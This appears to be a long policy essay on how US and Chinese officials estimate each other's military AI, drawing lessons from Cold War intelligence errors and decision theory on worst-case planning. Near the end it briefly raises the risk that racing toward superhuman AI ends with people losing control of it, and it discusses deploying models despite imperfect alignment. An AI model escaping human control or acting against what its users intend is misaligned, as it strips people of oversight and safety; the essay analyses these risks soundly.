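Political priorities affect what the agencies discuss. Gabbard said the assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. In 2025 the agencies expected the PLA to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that the 2026 edition omitted disinformation, although it called AI a defining technology of the century and noted its use in combat. The commission's findings in November suggest that China had not given up such campaigns. A threat can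 therefore disappear from a public assessment because Washington's priorities have changed, and outsiders who compare editions may wrongly conclude that China's behavior has changed.

Congress can also ask for classified briefings. These may be more pessimistic about Chinese AI than public assessments are, or may offer better evidence for the same view, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Whether policy assumes more than the intelligence

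Some of the Pentagon's AI policy would make sense whatever China did, such as giving staff tools to draft documents faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to millions of its staff. The platform launched with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon planned to add xAI's Grok in early 2026 for work with sensitive but unclassified information.

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 depends more on the threat from China. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to put AI first and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend. The department had just reported that China was catching up in language models and that the military AI it advertised was limited, but neither finding shows how much a slower, more careful rollout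 would harm the United States. Two months later Gabbard told senators that it would be critical for humans to remain in control of AI, and that its widespread adoption posed serious risks. Hegseth may have been right about which risk was greater, but this was his own judgment, and the published intelligence does not establish it.

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that American military and economic superiority would be endangered if the United States did not lead in AI, according to the Russian state agency's translation in RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). The headline attributes to him the claim that China could overtake the United States, but the quoted words describe only the consequence of losing the lead, not its probability. No intelligence estimate could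 contradict such a warning, so it can support an urgent program at almost any level of threat.

The commission made the most ambitious proposal. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. Supporters have to believe that concentrated spending could produce this technology soon and that whoever gets it first would gain a lasting advantage. If the purpose is to beat China, they must also believe that China is trying to build it. China's aim of leading in AI by 2030 is only partial evidence of this, since a country could lead in AI for factories, phones and drones without attempting general intelligence.

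A supporter could reply that an assessment written mainly for the next year is a poor guide to a technology that may take longer to develop, and that waiting for the agencies to confirm a Chinese program might mean starting too late. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it is not evidence that a Chinese program is probable.

Other policies rely more on evidence. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced rules for remote access to advanced chips. SANA reported that the rules will require foreign data centers serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify their users, and will require exporters to get additional licenses to ship advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The government was responding to analysts' finding that renting abroad is probably China's largest source of compute, and did not need to assume anything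 about what Chinese leaders might do with artificial general intelligence.

Claims made during budget debates can go far beyond the evidence. When President Trump called on Congress in December 2026 to approve $1.5 trillion for the military, he wrote that China was spending more than $4 trillion on its armed forces, including subsidies. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* compared this with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $336 billion for 2025. The Department of War's own estimate for 2024 was $304 billion to $377 billion. Trump's number is more than ten times the top of that range, so it exceeds even a worst-case reading of the department's estimate.

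### How Beijing judges American AI

China publishes no regular counterpart to the Pentagon's report. In its 2019 defense white paper, it accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority and warned of technological surprise and a widening gap between Chinese weapons and those of the leading powers. Together, these claims about American intentions and Chinese weakness resemble worst-case reasoning, but the white paper is older than every AI model now in use and contains no estimate of what American military AI can do.

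Foreigners depend heavily on the US Department of War for more recent Chinese opinion. The department reports that Beijing believes both American parties agree on containing China's rise, and that Chinese officials condemned export controls on advanced technology as a way to suppress their country's development. This account deserves some caution because the department is describing a rival's view of the US government. It is believable because Chinese officials have said much of this in public. But public complaints also serve to win sympathy and discourage further controls, and they may differ from what the PLA tells China's leaders in private.

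The PLA measures its concepts and weapons against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy". According to the department, it is training professional "blue forces" to imitate American equipment, organization and tactics in exercises. If these forces have only the AI that American units really use, the PLA is training against something like the most likely estimate, but if they have everything that American officials hope to build, it is training against the worst case. The department does not say which is true. It says PLA wargames rely heavily on quantitative analysis and simulation, so an exaggerated guess about American AI could produce a forecast that looks precise.

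The choices of Chinese military researchers and buyers are probably better evidence of how the PLA judges American AI than officials' statements are. PLA researchers have used American models to train their own, and procurement notices show military buyers looking for Nvidia chips. People seldom go to such trouble for products they consider inferior, so these choices suggest respect for American commercial technology. They are not evidence of what the PLA thinks of the American armed forces' ability to use that technology, and its opinion of that may well be lower.

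The two governments' suspicions reinforce each other most clearly over chip controls. Washington restricts chip exports to China partly because the PLA could use the chips. Beijing regards the restrictions as evidence that the United States is trying to contain China, and it funds its own chip industry in response, adding $47.5 billion to its semiconductor investment fund in May 2024. The Department of War then reports this drive for self-reliance to Congress as part of China's effort to dominate technologies with military uses.

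The department wrote in the preface to the same report that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". A Chinese planner who follows the usual advice to judge a rival by its capabilities would have to disregard that assurance. Michael's remark that technological leadership will decide economic as well as military power would give that planner another reason for suspicion.

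Beijing seems to give American intentions some weight. The department thinks that Chinese officials value talks, especially between working-level staff, partly because talks help them judge what Washington wants. Chinese officials also grant or refuse talks as a reward or punishment. In late 2024, the PLA refused a meeting with the secretary of defense and a call with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The AI dialogue announced by the two governments in September 2026 may give each side another chance to ask about the other's intentions.

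### American models that can break into networks

Public evidence is most limited on how China assesses American frontier models with strong hacking abilities. The Army Engineering University warning and the military visits to Zhipu suggest interest in powerful models, but neither provides an estimate of what American cyber forces could do with their own.

American developers have withheld some of their most dangerous models or given them only to selected users. A Chinese assessor who tests the public versions therefore learns only the minimum that American models can do, and American analysts who test Chinese models face the same limit. The developers' own reports give an estimate closer to the maximum. To judge where the military threat lies between the two, the assessor has to guess which models the American military has, whether its operators may use them without the public safeguards,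 and how often an attack that works in a test would work on a defended Chinese network.

American publicity could raise Chinese estimates of American military AI. The Pentagon promised that Grok would give its personnel a "decisive information advantage", and Gabbard told the Senate that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. But DefenseScoop reported that the first version of GenAI.mil received mixed reviews and left many users with questions. An analyst in Beijing who took the Pentagon's press release as proof of a working capability would be making the same mistake as an analyst in Washington who counted every PLA tender as a weapon.

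## Checking estimates against the Cold War record

Nobody outside the two governments can yet check American estimates of Chinese military AI, because the true figures are secret. American estimates of Soviet forces are easier to check, because the United States has declassified many of them and later learned how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had built. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, compared these estimates with the actual numbers. He drew mainly on the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts of the American intelligence agencies.

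To grade an assessor, a reviewer needs forecasts that give a quantity, a date and a range. Suppose the assessor intends nine in ten of the ranges to contain the true figure. The assessor is well calibrated if about that many do. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow, and if most of the misses fall on the same side, the assessor is also biased.

A tally of wrong forecasts can easily count the same mistake several times. The agencies forecast the number of Soviet warheads every year, and from 1978 to 1985 even the bottom of their range was higher than the number the Soviet Union deployed. Analysts tended to correct the current figure each year without changing the assumptions behind the forecast, so the eight wrong forecasts were closer to one repeated error than to eight separate ones.

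### How worst cases entered the estimates

Garthoff found that analysts judged Soviet intentions, forces and strategy by the worst case as well as the most likely one, and sometimes by the worst case alone. Nobody ever asked directly whether the United States should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but analysts often made it for them by leaning toward the worst plausible case. They believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean preparing more than necessary. In the submarine example, the analysts would have chosen the cabinet's planning case and presented it as their estimate.

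From 1946 to 1952, the agencies wrote separate papers on whether the Soviet Union intended to start a war and on what it could do if it attacked. The papers on capability usually described a worst case one and a half to two years ahead. As time passed, the analysts pushed the date later, so no event could prove the forecast wrong.

Garthoff also faulted the analysts for treating the Soviet threat as fixed. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be building weapons partly in response to American ones, or that their own estimates, by shaping American forces, might affect what it built next.

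### The forecasts and the later figures

Most of the figures below come from Garthoff's essay. The row on modernization comes from a 1989 CIA review, which Garthoff included in a companion collection of declassified documents. ICBM stands for intercontinental ballistic missile.

| Estimate and date | Forecast | Later-known figure | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high | Little evidence about factories, and wrong guesses about Soviet needs |
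| ICBMs, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high | No view of missile sites, and worst-case assumptions |
| Shorter-range missile launchers, 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 in 1964 | Too low | Analysts assumed that Moscow shared American priorities |
| ICBMs, October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low | Analysts assumed that Moscow wanted only a deterrent |
| Replacement of missiles and bombers, 1975 | Over 90 percent by 1985 | Under 60 percent | Too high | Analysts expected new weapons too early and in too great numbers |
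| Backfire bombers, Team B, 1976 | 500 by 1984 | 235 | Too high | The panel expected a build-up without economic limits |
| Growth of military spending, 1976–83 | 4–5 percent a year | About 2 percent | Too high | Analysts missed a halt in the growth of weapons purchases |

### The bomber and missile gaps

The bomber forecasts of 1955 to 1957 caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they based their forecasts on how many bombers they thought Soviet planners would need. In 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although its air force had no experience of refueling in flight, and it acquired only about 70. U-2 spy planes photographed the aircraft factories, and by 1958 the CIA's analysis of factory output had discredited the claim of a gap.

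By then officials were worrying about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The analysts also took seriously a boast by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that his factories would turn out missiles like sausages. (He was more truthful about his army. In 1960 he put its strength at about 3.6 million, the CIA checked its own estimate of 4.3 million, and the agencies concluded that he was substantially right.)

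U.S. intelligence agencies drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence about Soviet missiles. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period. CIA, Army and Navy analysts suspected technical trouble, while Air Force analysts concluded that the missile worked and was already being deployed. In June 1961 the Air Force still forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. The Army and Navy consistently gave lower and more accurate figures, so analysts could reasonably doubt the missile gap on the evidence available at the time.

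In 1961, satellite photography ended the argument over Soviet missile numbers by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only four of its bulky first ICBMs and was waiting for a better design. After that, U.S. intelligence agencies' counts of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate, and most of their serious errors were in forecasts.

The analysts overestimated the number of missiles that could reach the United States but underestimated the number aimed at Europe and Asia. They also underestimated the medium bomber force, expecting it to level off at about 700 when it grew to more than twice that by 1960. Weapons that could hit the United States mattered most to Americans, but Soviet planners gave priority to weapons that could reach NATO's nuclear forces nearby.

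### The underestimates of the 1960s

For six years after the missile gap was disproved, the agencies forecast too few Soviet ICBMs. In 1964 even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic, expected no more than 900 by mid-1970. The true figure was about 50 percent above the Air Force's maximum and nearly twice the top of the agencies' joint range.

The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent and that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and was building more than 1,000. The CIA's own review of February 1976, which Garthoff also collected, concluded that the analysts had given too much weight to the difficulties Moscow faced in catching up and too little to the political and military pressure to keep building.

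During these years the analysts could count existing Soviet missiles, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good, but they misjudged when Soviet leaders would decide to stop adding missiles. By 1970 they had become cautious enough to give a range of 1,350 to 2,100 ICBMs. The force peaked at about 1,600, within that range, but by then the two governments had agreed to limit their missiles. Garthoff also thought the range was too wide to be of much use.

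### Team B

The low forecasts made officials more worried about what the Soviet Union would do next. Some members of a presidential advisory board thought the official estimates were too complacent and proposed that an outside panel more skeptical of Soviet aims examine the same data. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed in 1976, and the panel became known as Team B.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff found that nearly all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile defense that never appeared. It also argued that the needs of the civilian economy had not restrained Soviet strategic forces and were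 unlikely to do so, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous. This reasoning was worse than a bad guess, because an assessor who uses it will raise the estimate whether or not evidence appears.

In *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), the Harvard historian who led the panel replied that critics had attacked the panel's motives and never asked whether its main conclusion was true. He argued that the panel's subject was Soviet intentions, but journalists and politicians kept answering that American forces were still stronger. He also thought American policy wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders accepted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear weapons serve only to deter.

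Others have defended the exercise but not all its conclusions. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's essay, agreed that Team B had made mistakes but thought it had forced analysts to see that Soviet leaders held different views about nuclear weapons, believing that more was better and that superiority was worth a great deal of money. Richard Betts of Columbia University thought setting competing biases openly against each other was a sound idea, and regretted that the exercise had ended before the two sides fully confronted each other.

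A CIA review from February 1976, months before Team B met, gives the panel some support. The agency's reviewers concluded that earlier estimates had failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build up its forces, and that Moscow took a highly competitive view of its strategic relationship with Washington. Pipes was also right that a biased author can reach a true conclusion. But Team B also made many claims about weapons, and its poor record on those is a reason to doubt its judgment of Soviet intentions. Garthoff found no evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. That does not fully answer Pipes, since a government may want superiority for prestige or bargaining power without expecting to win a war.

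The experiment was also lopsided, because the sponsors chose a panel that suspected the official estimates were too low and nobody appointed one to check whether they were too high. Garthoff thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

### Spending and new weapons

In the late 1970s American officials warned of a "spending gap". They believed Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, until CIA analysts found in 1982 that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent. Over seven years, annual growth of 4.5 percent compounds to 36 percent, while annual growth of 2 percent compounds to only 15 percent. Garthoff writes that Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, stopped mentioning the subject when the CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983.

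Yet the analysts had probably underestimated how heavily this spending weighed on the Soviet economy. They put it at about 15 to 17 percent of national output, which Garthoff considers almost certainly too low. The true share is still uncertain because Soviet officials set prices arbitrarily and did not know the full cost themselves.

Critics later accused the CIA of missing the Soviet economy's decline. MacEachin rejected the charge in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*. He excerpted 36 documents, many of them public from the start, to show that the agency had described a failing economy since the mid-1970s. He was defending his own work, since he had run the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, but a panel of outside economists had told Congress much the same in 1991. Berkowitz, in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, also found that the intelligence agencies had performed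 better than most people think.

The CIA's knowledge of the Soviet economy had little effect on the forecasts of Soviet weapons. In 1986 MacEachin's office tried to add a dissent to the annual estimate of strategic forces, arguing that Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, could not pay for the projected weapons and also revive the economy. The estimate went out without the dissent.

CIA analysts had noticed the problem four years earlier. Each weapon program in the forecast looked reasonable, but together the programs would have required a huge and unlikely increase in spending. The analysts could not tell which programs Moscow would cut, so they left them all in, and even the estimates' "low" forecasts were too high. They later devised a way to lower the total without naming the programs that would fail. It used thousands of Monte Carlo simulations, much as Epoch AI has done for smuggled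 chips.

The CIA's 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had predicted faster modernization than the Soviet Union achieved. Of 17 weapon systems, ten entered service later than forecast, six on time and one early. Technical trouble delayed some systems, and Moscow slowed others to comply with arms agreements. Analysts had also based their forecasts on the rapid missile deployments of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviet Union never came close to again. A new heavy bomber they expected in 1978 arrived in 1988.

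The reviewers also found that one forecast had been accurate by luck. In the mid-1970s the agencies' range for the total number of Soviet warheads contained the true figure, but only because two mistakes canceled out. The agencies had predicted only about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviet Union deployed, and they had expected new missiles to enter service much faster than they did. A reviewer who checked only the total would have missed both mistakes.

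The analysts were slow to change their assumptions. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a mid-1980s estimate, predicted that the Soviet Union would replace nearly all its intercontinental nuclear forces by the mid-1990s. More than a third of the way through that period, it had replaced about a tenth of its ICBMs. A December 1988 estimate still forecast extensive modernization of every part of the force by the late 1990s. Within a week, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, and three years later the Soviet Union dissolved.

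### Israel in 1973

Israel's intelligence failure of October 1973 shows that underestimating a threat can also do serious harm. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception".

That autumn Egypt moved troops and bridging equipment up to the Suez Canal, and Syria massed tanks opposite the Golan Heights. Israeli analysts saw both but explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and the Syrian ones as fear of an Israeli attack. Even when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families home, the head of military intelligence still thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, before Israel had mobilized most of its reserves, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

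The belief had some basis in intelligence about Egyptian thinking, and it had led military intelligence to predict correctly in May 1973 that no war would come, even as the army raised its readiness against a similar threat. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to fight a limited war. His troops would cross the canal and stay under the protection of their anti-aircraft missiles, so he did not need the long-range bombers.

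The Israeli analysts had inferred Egypt's intentions from a gap in its capability, as the British Chiefs of Staff had done when they expected Germany to wait until 1942. An assessor who ignored intentions and counted the tanks and bridges would have called up the reserves in October. The same assessor would also have called them up in May, when Egypt did not attack. Whether a country can tolerate such false alarms depends on how it weighs them against missed attacks.

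Better photographs would probably not have helped, because the analysts already had an innocent explanation for what they saw. By contrast, American agencies changed their minds at once when a U-2 photographed long-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. They had unanimously judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put such missiles there, but the photographs had no other plausible explanation.

### Which way the errors ran

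Garthoff concludes that American analysts generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War. The main exception was the ICBM forecasts of 1963 to 1968, and the estimates of shorter-range missiles and medium bombers were exceptions too. In the early 1950s the analysts also missed a large increase in Soviet military manpower. Their figure stayed between 4 million and 4.5 million while the true number rose from less than 4 million to nearly 6 million and then fell back.

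Whether analysts guessed too high or too low depended largely on what they assumed about Moscow's aims. They guessed too high when they assumed it would build everything it could as fast as it could, and too low when they assumed it would be content with a modest deterrent. A planner therefore cannot correct an estimate by dividing it by an average rate of exaggeration. The forecast of 500 ICBMs for 1961 was 125 times too high, but the forecast of 1964 was already too low, so marking it down would have increased the error.

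Many of the people who evaluated the Cold War estimates had also helped produce them. Garthoff had worked at the CIA, MacEachin had run one of its offices and Pipes had led Team B. Rosen thought it best to leave the final judgment to younger scholars. The record also covers only one country's estimates of one rival, mostly of weapons that analysts could count in photographs.

### Using the record when the rival is building software

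From 1961 the agencies could usually tell how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and because silos take years to build, they could also roughly predict how many it would have in the next year or two. Chip factories and data centers also take years to build and can be photographed, but no photograph will reveal a model that a rival has trained and not released. An assessor of AI may therefore be as uncertain about a rival's present capabilities as the analysts of the 1960s were about Soviet forces five years ahead.

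The overestimates of the 1980s are a reason to doubt forecasts that China will field on schedule every drone or command system it is developing. Such systems tend to arrive late, as the Soviet bomber did. The same doubt should not extend to the AI models themselves, because armed forces can copy them within days.

American analysts may also assume again that a rival wants what Americans want. Because many American developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence, analysts may look for a Chinese program with the same goal. China's equivalent of the shorter-range missiles might be less striking, such as cheap software that helps ships and drones find targets around Taiwan. Nobody can yet show that analysts are making this mistake, but they can guard against it by estimating the two kinds of program separately.

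Team B and the Israeli analysts both had theories that could explain away almost any evidence. This danger is greater with software, because a secret program may look the same from outside as no program. Before the evidence arrives, assessors can write down what would raise or lower their estimate, and if they can think of nothing that would lower it, they are not really making an estimate.

In 1989 the CIA's reviewers recommended that the agencies publish a check on their forecasts every year and compare the newest forecast with all those of the previous ten years, because comparing it only with the previous year's had hidden the trend. Assessors of AI could have a useful record of their own errors in two or three years, because a forecast of how many accelerators Chinese factories will make next year, or how many months the best Chinese model will trail the best American one, can be checked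 within a year or so. CIA analysts needed about eight years, from 1974 to 1982, to see that the forecasts of Soviet modernization were consistently too high.

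## Weighing the cost of underestimating against the cost of overestimating

American analysts overestimated Soviet forces more often than they underestimated them, but a planner could accept that record and still want high estimates, because one missed attack may do more harm than building many unneeded missiles. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former secretary of defense, took this view in 1993, after the GAO concluded that military officials had exaggerated the Soviet threat. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) quotes him as saying that planners should always use worst-case analysis because "You can't afford to be wrong." He was right up to a point, and simple algebra can show where his argument stops holding.

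### The chance that justifies preparing

Suppose a rival is either strong or weak, and a government must decide whether to prepare before it knows which. Let p be the chance that the rival is strong. If the rival is strong and the government has not prepared, it suffers a loss U. If the rival is weak and the government has prepared, it has wasted O. In the other two cases the government has chosen correctly and suffers no extra loss. The expected loss is therefore pU without preparation and (1 − p)O with it. Preparing is better when pU is the larger of the two, which means when

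p > O / (O + U).

If being unprepared would cost 50 times as much as preparing needlessly, then U = 50, O = 1 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The government should prepare even if it is 97 percent sure that the rival is weak. The values in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured how the cost of losing a war compares with the cost of building unneeded frigates.

The result supports Weinberger's caution but not his "always". At these values, a government should not prepare against a danger that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. It should prepare against every conceivable danger only if preparing costs nothing or the possible loss has no limit.

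The threshold also helps explain why planners keep to high estimates even in a recession. The money spent on unneeded weapons could then do more good elsewhere, so O rises. But doubling O from 1 to 2 raises the threshold only from 2 percent to 4, so a recession alone seldom changes the decision. Voters may lose patience before planners do. Martin, in *The Influence of Soviet Military Doctrine on Western Strategy*, recalls how fear of the Soviet Union eased after the Korean War and Stalin's death, and observes that worst-case planning is "never available for long in consumer democracies".

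### How high to plan

Governments usually have to decide how much to prepare as well as whether to. In the example of the rival submarine fleet, suppose the planners lose U for each boat they fail to prepare for and O for each boat they prepare for that never appears. Adding one boat to the planning case saves U if the fleet turns out to be larger than the current planning case and wastes O if it does not. The planners should keep adding boats until the chance of a larger fleet has fallen to O/(U + O). The best planning case is therefore the U/(U + O) quantile of their estimate, which means the real fleet has a U/(U + O) chance of being that size or smaller. With U = 50 and O = 1, this is the 98th percentile.

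Suppose the analysts' uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on their most likely estimate of 50 boats, with a one in ten chance of more than 60. A cabinet that plans for 60 is acting as if each boat too few in its plans would do nine times as much harm as each boat too many. Planning for the worst case of 70 would require a ratio of about 190, and planning for the 90 boats that an anxious colleague proposed would require one of nearly seven million. No analyst knows the far end of such a curve well enough to take the last figure literally, but a minister who plans for 90 should be able to explain why underestimating would be so much more harmful than overestimating.

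The quantile rule assumes that losses grow in proportion to the shortfall. If a navy can manage when it is two frigates short but would lose the war if it were fifteen short, its planners should focus mainly on the level that prevents defeat, which may be above or below 66.

The rule also depends on analysts reporting the number they think most likely. Suppose they add the safety margin themselves and report 66 boats as their best estimate, much as Garthoff found American analysts doing with Soviet forces. Planners who then add the same margin again will prepare for 82 boats, when the chance that the rival has more than that is about one in 50,000. With AI, an assessor who multiplies several high guesses may produce an estimate above the 99th percentile before any planner sees it.

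### When preparing provokes the rival

So far the calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed. Garthoff thinks American analysts made this mistake partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. But a rival may be frightened by the preparations and respond. If preparing raises the chance of a war costing W by d, it is worthwhile only when

pU > (1 − p)O + dW.

The threshold for p becomes (O + dW)/(O + U). Let W be 200. If preparing adds one percentage point to the chance of war (d = 0.01), the threshold rises from 2 percent to about 6 percent. If it adds five points (d = 0.05), the threshold is about 22 percent. If it adds 25 points, the government should not prepare even if it is certain that the rival is strong.

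Hawks and doves disagree mainly about d, the amount by which preparing raises the chance of war. Doves expect the security dilemma to make it large. Hawks think that a well-armed country deters attack, which would make d very small or negative. If preparing reduces the chance of war by half a percentage point, the threshold for preparing falls to zero, and any larger reduction would justify arming even against a rival known to be weak. Two officials can agree on every fact about the rival's forces and still disagree about whether to arm. Martin notes that writers on arms control who consider alarmism the more common error tend to believe in a cycle of action and reaction, and to expect better information to calm both sides.

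Former Soviet officials gave interviewers evidence for both views. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, American ICBM deployments convinced the Soviet high command that the missiles were first-strike weapons, although McNamara had presented American forces as a means of retaliation. This is the reaction doves fear. But the high command also believed that it had to avoid nuclear war at "all costs", and a 1968 Defense Ministry study found that Moscow could not win one even by striking first. A build-up may therefore alarm a rival and lead it to arm without making it much more willing to fight.

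Stigler (2016) recalls in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and even". With the values used here, a rise of one third in the chance of war adds an expected loss of 67, which is more than the whole loss from being unprepared. Stigler argues that the United States could have tolerated the missiles, since the Soviet arsenal later grew from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000 without a war. His argument relies on hindsight. Leaving the missiles in Cuba also carried some risk of war, and d is only the difference between that risk and the risk of war from forcing them out.

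### Choosing without probabilities

A planner may have no defensible value for p. Several decision rules work without one, but they can give different answers. Suppose a government can choose a small, medium or crash program against three possible rivals. The figures are total losses, including spending and war damage.

| Program | Weak rival | Strong rival | Extreme rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 40 | 100 |
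| Medium | 20 | 22 | 95 |
| Crash | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Minimax compares only the worst results, so it selects the crash program, whose worst loss is 90. The crash program loses 5 less than the medium program against the extreme rival but at least 38 more against either of the others. Its average loss is lower only if the extreme rival is more than seven times as likely as the other two together.

Under minimax regret, the government compares each program's loss with the lowest loss possible against the same rival. The difference is the program's regret, and the government chooses the program whose largest regret is smallest. Against the weak rival, the crash program has a loss of 60 and the small one a loss of 5, so the crash program's regret is 55. The largest regret is 18 for the small program and 15 for the medium one, so the government chooses the medium program. This rule gives more protection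 against overspending because waste adds to regret. But the choice can depend on options that nobody wants. If an official adds the option of doing nothing, with losses of 0, 80 and 120, the medium program's largest regret rises to 20 and the government chooses the small program instead.

Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, proposes robust satisficing. The planner decides on the worst outcome the country could tolerate, then chooses the option that stays within this limit over the widest range of errors in the estimate. The choice can therefore change with the limit even when the evidence stays the same. If the country can tolerate a loss of 30, the medium program is best because it stays within the limit against both the weak and the strong rival. If it can tolerate only 10, only the small program can stay within the limit at all. If it can tolerate 92, only the crash program stays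 within the limit against all three rivals.

Ben-Haim, an engineer who works on decisions under severe uncertainty, argues that ignorance and deception often make probabilities unknowable. His method can lead a planner to reject the minimax choice, but it does not always favor restraint. He applies it to Israel's decision to attack its neighbors in June 1967. On the best available understanding, waiting looked better than attacking, but its outcome was also more uncertain. If that understanding was badly wrong, attacking might have been more likely to keep losses tolerable. He does not claim that Israeli leaders reasoned this way, but he concludes that deterrence can fail even when both sides' best estimates favor peace. A weakness of his method is that the planner must decide which errors count as large, which is hard without some idea of how likely they are.

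### Costs that budgets hide

Planners tend to set O too low, because a budget records the price of an unneeded weapon but not what the money and attention could have achieved elsewhere. Cahn, a former arms-control official, blamed the American build-up of the 1980s for neglected schools, roads and health care, and for making the country the world's greatest debtor. Lower taxes also added to the debt, but none of this damage appeared in the Pentagon's accounts. The GAO also found that officials had underrated existing American weapons and overrated new ones. Both errors made new weapons look more necessary, although overrating a new weapon is the opposite of assuming the worst.

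Concentrating on one rival can also lead a government to neglect other threats. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on advanced AI and war has dealt almost entirely with great powers rather than with civil wars, proxy wars and armed groups. They point to drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though these depended on human skill, not AI. They do not estimate the risk of a great-power war, so they cannot say which danger is greater. Stigler adds that acting against an exaggerated threat may create a real one. In his view, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was the main cause of the rise of several terrorist groups, including the Islamic State.

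An extreme estimate can also lead officials to despair. If they believe a rival's software will get through any defense, they may stop paying for defenses that would work against a weaker attacker. In the table above, the crash program saves only 10 of the 100 that would be lost to the extreme rival under the small program. A minister who considers only that rival might conclude that no program is worth much, although the medium one would nearly halve the loss to the strong rival.

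Fear of falling behind can also push a government to use AI before testing it properly. In the memo that told commanders to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also said the department now treats test and evaluation, contracting and restrictions on data sharing as "operational risks". He ordered monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this rewards adoption instead of reliability. Some of the barriers may be needless paperwork, but a department that counts tests only as delays ignores the failures those tests would have prevented.

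### The argument from a decisive AI lead

Some strategists think that AI makes U almost unlimited. They expect that whichever country first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. If U rises from 50 to 50,000 and O stays at 1, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.002 percent, and almost any sign of a rival program would justify a crash effort.

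But racing to build such AI could also end in catastrophe, either through nuclear war or because people lose control of the AI. If such a catastrophe would be as bad as domination by the rival, W is as large as U. O then hardly matters, and the stakes cancel out however high they are, so the condition for racing becomes p > d. The government should race only if racing is more likely to prevent the rival's domination than to cause a catastrophe.

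In this comparison, p is the chance that four things are all true: AI can give a decisive advantage, the rival is seeking it, the rival would otherwise get it first, and racing would prevent this. If each had a 30 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, p would be less than 1 percent. Racing would then be a mistake if it raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

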